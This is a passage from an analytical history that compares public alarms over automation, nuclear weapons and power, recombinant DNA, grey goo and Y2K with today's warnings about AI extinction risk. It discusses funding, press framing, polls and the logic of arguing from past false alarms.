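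In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum warning that jobs were threatened by "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The 26 signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They argued that such machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, so wages could no longer be the main way of sharing out income. They estimated that over 8 million Americans wanted work and had none, twice the official figure. By their count, the country had added 4.3 million jobs from 1957 to 1962, but private industry had created only about 200,000 of them through its own efforts. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, not to slow the machines down.

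A national commission on automation followed, but Johnson (1964) had already proposed it in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, 13 days before the date on their letter. W. H. Ferry, who received the White House's polite reply, worked at a Californian think tank that had grown out of a fund endowed by the Ford Foundation, so philanthropic money backed this alarm too. According to Penn State, makers of business machines ran a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs.

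American unemployment fell below 4% in 1966. The commission reported that year that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work. Tax cuts and the Vietnam War had helped lower unemployment, and the signatories could point out that they had warned that military spending was propping up employment. But private employers went on adding jobs for decades, although the memorandum had said that they had almost stopped. In 1971 a New York Times reporter whom Martin quotes judged that computers had been less useful than their supporters supposed and far less harmful than their detractors claimed.

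### The bomb and a television film

The first people to warn of a nuclear arms race had helped build the bomb. In June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago urged the government not to use the weapon on Japan without first demonstrating it. After the war, some of them founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to alert the public.

People believed the warnings about nuclear war but mostly carried on as before. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. Americans thought a nuclear war would probably kill them, and respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Yet most people seldom thought about it. They told pollsters they wanted both sides to freeze their arsenals, but took no other action. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three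 chance of dying and went on with her normal life.

In Fiske's review, antinuclear activists differed from other people less in their opinions than in how often they thought about the danger and whether they believed they could do anything about it. The quarter of American voters who think extinction by AI is likely but leave AI out of their top two issues are behaving much like the people who weren't activists, so their ranking is weak evidence that they don't mean what they tell pollsters.

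By the autumn of 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from cities burning in a nuclear war would block out the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how Sagan hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli and announced the theory in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October, weeks before the scientific paper came out. A box in the article, headed "Something you can do", suggested writing to the American and Soviet leaders. The launch was at least as carefully prepared as Jacob Coxon's seems to have been. The publicity was not evidence that the calculation was right, and researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

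On 20 November ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to an estimated 80 million to 100 million people. Researchers had prepared surveys, so this is one of the best-studied cases of a mass warning about catastrophe. According to Fiske, people thought more about nuclear war for several weeks and some contacted antinuclear groups for information, but many studies found no effect on which policies they supported. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports surveys of random national samples taken before and after the broadcast that evening. The one surprising change was in favour of President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up the film's admirers had hoped to discredit.

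Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) thought in *Fallout From The Day After* that such polls had missed a good deal. They questioned people two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found substantial changes in how people felt about nuclear war. People were less confident that they could help prevent one, but more likely to say they would act. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film, which the researchers attributed to the controversy around it. Other news may have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

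The studies mostly measured different things. The film affected how often people thought about nuclear war and how they felt, but hardly changed what they wanted the government to do. Powell found that Americans' sense that a nuclear war was near had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the burst of publicity came. Researchers who looked only at the newspapers of late 1983 would have put the peak of public fear in the wrong year.

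President Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", according to Mental Floss. He concluded that America needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Four years later, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a class of missiles. The diary doesn't show that the film led to the treaty, but polls of the public could not have detected an influence on the president.

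### Two reactor accidents

The press took little notice when part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, but a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 received heavy coverage for weeks. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani emphasized this contrast in a 1989 article on nuclear power. According to the summary in Scribd's *Media Influence on Nuclear Opinion*, they treated coverage and public opinion as parallel systems in which people make sense of an issue, rather than treating one as the cause of the other. In 1966 journalists still saw nuclear power mainly as progress. By 1979 they had other ways to frame it, including as a technology running out of control and as an industry that answered to nobody. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* gives Time magazine's cover line "Nuclear Nightmare" as a classic example.

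The second accident was also more serious and lasted longer, so frames cannot explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that an incident becomes a symbol only if journalists already have a frame for it. If so, two decades of writing about runaway AI may have done little to raise public concern at the time but a good deal to shape how reporters understood the Hugging Face attack.

In February 1976 three General Electric engineers also resigned, saying that nuclear reactors were unsafe. They had links to a group campaigning for a Californian ballot measure to restrict nuclear plants, and they timed their announcement to help the measure. Voters rejected it by about two to one. The engineers later advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a reactor, which opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Their warning reached far more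 people once it could be tied to an accident, which is close to how Coxon explains his own success.

Opposition to nuclear power did not fade the way Downs's cycle would suggest. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) ranks it among the main obstacles to building new plants in the United States, even after decades of research into people's attitudes. The danger was real but smaller than many people feared. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and the World Health Organization has estimated that up to 4,000 of those most exposed might eventually die of it. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity. Where campaigners stopped reactors and coal was burned instead, more people probably died as a result. People who want to restrict AI have to consider a similar possibility, since delaying a medical use also harms the patients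 it would have helped.

### Biologists stop work

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines the next year.

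Public research budgets funded both the experiments and the efforts to limit their risks. The organisers admitted a few journalists, who had to hold their reports until the meeting was over, and much of the coverage portrayed the scientists as responsible. The public had little part in the debate until 1976, when the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought up Frankenstein and the city held hearings on Harvard's planned laboratory. A board of residents without expertise in the field studied the question for months, then let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

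No one is known to have fallen ill because of recombinant DNA, even though the American government relaxed its rules from the late 1970s and the number of experiments grew enormously. The precautions might explain the lack of illness under the stricter rules, so the lack of illness after they were relaxed is better evidence that the fear was mistaken.

AI researchers admire this episode, which is why Eric Horvitz's panel met at Asilomar. The biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. There were few of them, most depended on public grants, and a months-long pause did them little harm. They also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but drew a complaint much like the one AI ethics researchers make about AI safety.

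### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He was enthusiastic about them, but warned that badly designed ones might multiply until they had consumed all living things. This scenario became known as "grey goo". Drexler also co-founded the Foresight Institute, which relied on donations from people who shared his interest.

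The idea reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. His actual concern was the health and environmental effects of very small particles. He wrote the following year that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe in self-replicating robots that would devour the planet.

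The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. In 2004 they dismissed grey goo as a concern for the foreseeable future and recommended research on whether nanoparticles were toxic. Drexler himself wrote that year that nobody would need self-replicating machines to manufacture things at the nanoscale. A celebrated essay and a prince had produced headlines but not much public concern, and polls in those years found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

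Of all these alarms, grey goo has the closest connection to AI risk. Some of Drexler's admirers were also transhumanists on Yudkowsky's mailing lists, and Drexler later worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. A sceptic can fairly point out that this circle has worried about a runaway technology before. But the fact that grey goo never appeared shows mainly that nobody built Drexler's machines. Companies have built AI systems of the general kind that worried Yudkowsky, although the feared superintelligence does not yet exist.

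### The year 2000

To save memory, programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. A few of them pointed this out in the 1970s. Wider alarm began in 1993, when the consultant Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade newspaper Computerworld. By 1999 the press was running stories about families storing food and power stations failing.

Companies and governments paid for the Y2K repairs because the faulty systems were their own. The consultancy Gartner, which sold advice on the subject, estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who expected major problems fell during 1999, as organisations announced that they were ready.

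Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and American intelligence lost some satellite data for a few days. Many people concluded that the Y2K problem had been a hoax, which understandably annoyed programmers who had spent years correcting dates.

Countries that did less to fix the Year 2000 bug offer a rough test of whether the effort was needed. Italy and Russia started late, spent little and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. But they also relied less on old custom-built software and received corrected versions of common programs from suppliers abroad. The bug itself was real, since anyone could set a test computer's clock forward and watch it fail. Warnings about superintelligence can't be tested as simply, and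 no country could serve as a comparison, because a system that escaped control in one place would not stay there.

### The cases side by side

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power have separate rows here because they turned out so differently.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Who paid | How the press framed it | What the public thought | What was done | How the danger turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
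| Computers and automation | Social critics; builders played it down | A think tank for the critics, industry for the reassurance | Awe at thinking machines | Many thought computers had no limits | A national commission | No lasting mass unemployment |
| Nuclear weapons | Scientists who built the bomb | Governments for the weapons; supporters and foundations for the campaigns | Apocalypse | Expected to die in a war, seldom thought about it | Arms treaties | No nuclear war since 1945; the danger remains |
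| Nuclear power | Campaigners and a few engineers | Mostly supporters' donations | Progress, later runaway technology | Growing, lasting opposition | Stricter rules, fewer new plants | Real, but smaller than feared |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers in the field | Public research budgets | Responsible scientists, later Frankenstein | Mostly local disputes | A pause, then safety rules | No known illness |
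| Nanotechnology | An enthusiast and a computer executive | Private supporters | Grey goo | Most had heard little | An official inquiry | Nobody built the machines |
| Year 2000 problem | Programmers and consultants | Owners of the systems | Countdown to collapse | Worry fell before the date | Very expensive repairs | Few failures |
| AI | Essayists and philosophers, then leading researchers and company heads | Technology donors, later AI companies too | Mostly business, with bursts about extinction | Widespread unease, low priority | Summits, test institutes, some laws | Unknown |

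Physicists, biologists and programmers all warned about their own work before the builders of AI did, although people often call the AI warnings unprecedented. The AI warnings differ in who gives them and what those people do next. Berg's colleagues stopped their experiments, and the General Electric engineers left their jobs. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a statement about extinction as the heads of AI companies, then went on building and selling the product. Makers of business machines in the 1960s, and cigarette companies before them, gave no such warnings about their products. The AI warnings are harder to interpret because the builders know enough about the technology to be worth listening to, but their conduct raises doubts about how strongly they believe what they say.

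The difference in early funding is also one of degree. Foresight had supporters and the automation critics had a think tank, but no earlier concern in the table had as much private funding for as long before most people had heard of it. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants eight years before the jump in Pew's figures. In the earlier cases, governments or the technology's owners usually paid for the research that settled how serious the danger was. With AI, private donors have paid for much of the independent research, and many of them believed in the danger before they funded it.

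The third difference is that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day. Radio is the closest earlier case. In 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, while parents' magazines warned that it was capturing their children. But people did not fear that radio might end humanity, as they did with nuclear weapons, which were never a household product. Orben's history suggests that fear of AI should fade with daily use. It has not done so yet, but ChatGPT was less than four years old when Coxon resigned, and concern about television lasted for decades.

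### "They were wrong before"

The argument from past false alarms appears in academic writing as well as on social media. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, on fear of technology among psychologists, claims that early concerns about a technology have repeatedly proved inflated, and then inaccurate once most people had adopted it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* more cautiously suggests that some worries about AI may subside, as worries about portable cameras, drones and wearable devices did.

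A worry about a technology can fade even if it was correct. People who objected to portable cameras feared that strangers would photograph them without asking. Strangers now do so constantly, and most people have got used to it. Whether the fear was a false alarm depends on whether the loss of privacy was harmful, and the drop in complaints doesn't settle that.

The list of past alarms is also a biased sample. Writers repeat the story that Socrates thought writing would weaken people's memories because it is funny. But when a warning proves right, as with asbestos, it becomes ordinary knowledge and people stop thinking of it as an alarm. Something similar happens when a warning leads to a repair, as with the year 2000 problem. People still remember the alarm about the ozone layer because scientists could measure the damage. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators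 would destroy ozone, other scientists found a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut the gases two years later.

In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, each of which somebody had called needless regulation. They agreed about only four: the 1976 American swine flu programme, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. Most of the rest were real risks, open questions, choices between two risks, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

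This shows that people use the phrase "false alarm" far too freely, but it can't show how often alarms are false. An alarm that governments ignored could not count as needless regulation, however silly it was, so grey goo would have been excluded. The agency also favours precaution, and most of its other cases are warnings that came true. Readers would expect nearly every alarm to be right if they knew only its report, and nearly every one to be wrong if they knew only the history of radio and comic books.

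Even a perfect record of false alarms would be weak evidence against a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose 20 earlier warnings of catastrophe each had the same independent chance *p* of coming true, and none did. The probability of that record is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about one in a million if *p* is 50%, but 36% if *p* is 5%. The record would therefore be strong evidence against the view that such warnings are usually right, but very weak evidence against a 5% chance, which was the median answer of AI researchers. It is weaker still as evidence about extinction, because if an earlier warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

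The calculation also treats all warnings as alike, when they plainly aren't. A better comparison would take into account what the people who gave a warning knew and whether anyone could check it. When American officials held a one-day hearing on leaded petrol in 1925, many experts warned that it would damage health. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and another additive, alcohol, worked equally well. The industry went ahead and for decades supplied nearly all the research on the subject. Independent scientists showed only in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. The delay was longer with asbestos. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that the dust harmed workers, but Britain didn't ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999.

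Deane could look at the dust under a microscope and visit the people who breathed it. People can observe some present-day harms of AI just as directly, and some may well follow the same course, with early complaints, long denials and late rules. The warning about superintelligence is more like the physicists' warning of June 1945, which rested on an argument about what governments would do with a weapon nobody had yet used. The physicists were right about the arms race, but the war they feared has not happened so far.
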